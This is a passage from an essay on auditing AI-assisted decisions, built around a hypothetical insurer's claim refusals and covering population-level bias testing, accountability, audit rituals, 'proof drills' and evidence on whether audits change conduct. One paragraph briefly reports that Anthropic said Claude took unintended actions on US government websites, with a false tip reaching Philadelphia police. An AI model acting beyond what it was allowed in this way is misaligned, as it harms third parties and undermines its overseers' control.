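Even then, the reader may not need to examine the model's internals. Anyone could have found the pneumonia network's fault by running it on the same patient with and without asthma, but they would have had to think of trying asthma. Knowledge of the internals is most useful for finding faults that nobody thought to test for. Researchers can't yet use it to reliably identify the grounds for a particular refusal by a large language model.

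### What single files hide

Suppose the insurer refuses 12% of claims from people born in the country and 18% of claims from people born abroad. An auditor opens 50 of the refusals. Each refusal cites a real exclusion that arguably applies and has two approvals, and its handler opened the notes. Every file looks correct, so the auditor has found nothing that explains the difference in refusal rates.

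The gap might be due to chance. With 100 claims in each group, the 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −4 to 16 percentage points. With 1,000 in each group, it runs from about 3 to 9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The difference between the two groups' refusal rates might also have an innocent cause. The insurer might refuse 30% of claims for joint injuries and 10% of all others, regardless of who makes them. If joint injuries make up 10% of one group's claims and 40% of the other's, the groups' refusal rates would be 12% and 18%.

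The same two rates can also arise from unfair treatment. Suppose that in both groups 10% of claims are clearly excluded, 80% are clearly valid and 10% are borderline, meaning that a competent handler could defend either answer. If the insurer refuses 20% of the borderline claims from people born in the country and 80% of those from people born abroad, the overall rates are again 12% and 18%. Someone born abroad with a borderline claim is then four times as likely to be refused, yet each refusal is defensible when read alone. An auditor who opens only refusals will miss the unfairness, because the evidence for it comes from comparing them with similar claims that the insurer paid.

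The auditor can use population-level testing to distinguish these explanations. When the auditor compares refusal rates among similar claims, the gap disappears if joint injuries caused it, but remains if the insurer treats borderline claims differently. The auditor can also re-run the assistant on the same files with only the place of birth changed. If the drafts stay the same, the gap probably comes from the handlers or from something in the files that is correlated with place of birth, such as translation quality.

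A single case can also suggest discrimination that a wider analysis does not find. Cobbe and colleagues mention the Apple Card, which regulators investigated after complaints that its algorithm gave men higher credit limits than women. One customer had reported a limit 20 times his wife's. New York's financial regulator analysed nearly 400,000 applications and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

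A population test can't replace the individual file, though. In the borderline example, the insurer refuses 80 borderline claims out of every 1,000 from people born abroad. About 60 of those would have succeeded at the other group's rate, but the statistics don't show which 60. The claimant could learn that the insurer treats people like them unfairly without learning whether it treated their own claim unfairly. The test also needs data on where claimants were born, which many insurers have good reasons not to collect.

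### Whether the reader can do anything about it

Organisations sometimes face consequences when problems with their AI are exposed. Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee after outsiders checked its references. After its October report, Anthropic said it was changing its training to make the reported behaviour less likely, and Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the White House directed AI firms to secure their systems. But the Philadelphia police, whom the false tip had affected most directly, could do little more than criticise Anthropic publicly.

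Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a record gives "answerability, not accountability, on its own". An organisation is answerable if somebody has to explain what it did. Accountability, they say, also requires that the explanation can lead to a suitable response, such as a correction, compensation, a change in the institution or a penalty. They also warn that records of dissent written after a decision make it look as if an objection was heard, when by then it could no longer have changed anything.

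Their proposals are mainly for the companies that build the most advanced AI, but they want every organisation that uses AI in its decisions to answer the same questions. An acceptable answer includes an identifiable person with the authority to decide, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a power to stop the system. Someone must have used that power or tested it under independent observation, and if nobody has, the organisation should admit that.

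For the insurer, such an answer might be that the head of claims has had the power to switch off the assistant since 1 January, that the insurer reversed 31 of the 212 refusals claimants challenged last year, and that it switched the assistant off for a day in May while its auditor watched. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge the most informative figure. It is a good choice, but a low number could mean either that the refusals were sound or that the insurer ignores complaints.

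They would judge a decision by how it was made rather than by its outcome, because people judged on outcomes avoid difficult cases. A surgeon, for example, can keep the death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. Similarly, a claims handler who feared blame for every overturned refusal might pay doubtful claims. The insurer would then get fewer complaints, but its other customers would pay higher premiums to cover those claims.

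The claimant does not need power over the insurer, as long as they can complain to somebody who has it, such as an ombudsman who can order the insurer to pay.

### Comfort instead of control

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting professor Michael Power argued that auditors increasingly examined organisations' systems of control instead of the work itself. He drew largely on the spread of auditing in Britain since the 1980s. In his view, an organisation can satisfy auditors by adding procedures while its work continues much as before, so the audit reassures managers and the public but provides little control. Failures don't discredit auditing either, because people usually respond to a scandal by demanding more of it.

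This could happen at the insurer. If managers required a page reference to the medical notes for each refusal and handlers got it from the assistant, the board would see a chart showing that 100% of refusals had a reference. Everyone would be reassured, but handlers might be reading the notes no more often than in March.

Power described a tendency but did not measure how common it is, so the criticism doesn't show that audits are usually empty. It applies best to audits that check only policies and procedures. Auditors who reconstruct a letter from the records, or compare refusal rates between groups, at least examine what the organisation did. These checks can also become rituals, particularly if the organisation chooses which letters to examine.

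### Rehearsing a reconstruction

*Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (Kostakis Bouzoukas, The Regulatory Review, March 2026) suggests that organisations test whether their controls work before anyone complains, by regularly rehearsing how they would reconstruct a real case. In a "proof drill", a team from several departments takes one recent outcome that AI influenced and assembles a compact file of evidence within a fixed time. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where organisations run exercises because a written plan doesn't guarantee that people can carry it out.

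Bouzoukas gives the example of a firm that uses an AI tool to sort customer complaints, some of them about safety. During an inquiry, a reviewer asks why one complaint got a low priority, what information the system relied on, who reviewed the result and what changed afterwards. The firm can produce an ethics statement and a chart of its governance structure, but no timestamped record connecting the complaint, the tool's output, any human review and the final priority. The reviewer has to rely on inference and the firm's own account.

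The file from a drill should contain four things:

- the input, the output, the action taken and any human edits, all with times;
- the system as it was then, including the model version, instructions and main settings, with approvals for any important changes;
- the inputs that materially shaped the outcome, and where they came from;
- the person responsible, the checks that took place, monitoring results for the period, and the reasons for any important changes made later.

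A retrieval log alone cannot satisfy the third item. The list also has no separate entry for the organisation's own policies, so the insurer would need to add Rules 1 and 2 as they stood in March.

Bouzoukas treats an organisation's failure to assemble the file in time as a sign of a weak control, not as proof of wrongdoing. Somebody must then fix the gap and repeat the test. If the insurer had run a drill in February and found that its software didn't log which documents handlers opened, it could have added the log before our claimant's letter went out. A drill in June would have been too late for that letter but would have helped later claimants.

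A drill on last week's letter may succeed because the staff still remember it and no one has deleted anything. The insurer should also have an outsider pick letters at random from eight months ago. Even then, a drill mainly tests whether the team can establish the facts. It also makes a few people read one file, but a team could pass with a perfect file even if the decision it documents was terrible.

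### Whether audits change what organisations do

There seems to be no evidence yet on whether proof drills change conduct, and Bouzoukas offers none. The evidence on AI audits in general is limited and mixed.

The best-known success involved no internal records. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a test of three companies' face-analysis software, which misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for this group. The comparison suggests that publicly naming the companies helped, but five companies are too few to prove it.

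A legal duty to audit has had less visible results. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish a summary. *Null Compliance*, by Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it.

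Stronger evidence comes from outside AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), some plants instead got a randomly assigned auditor who was paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the auditor's measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The effect might be smaller for AI, because pollution is easier to measure than the fairness of a refusal letter. But the insurer also chooses and pays its own auditor, and a regulator could change that before the logs improve.
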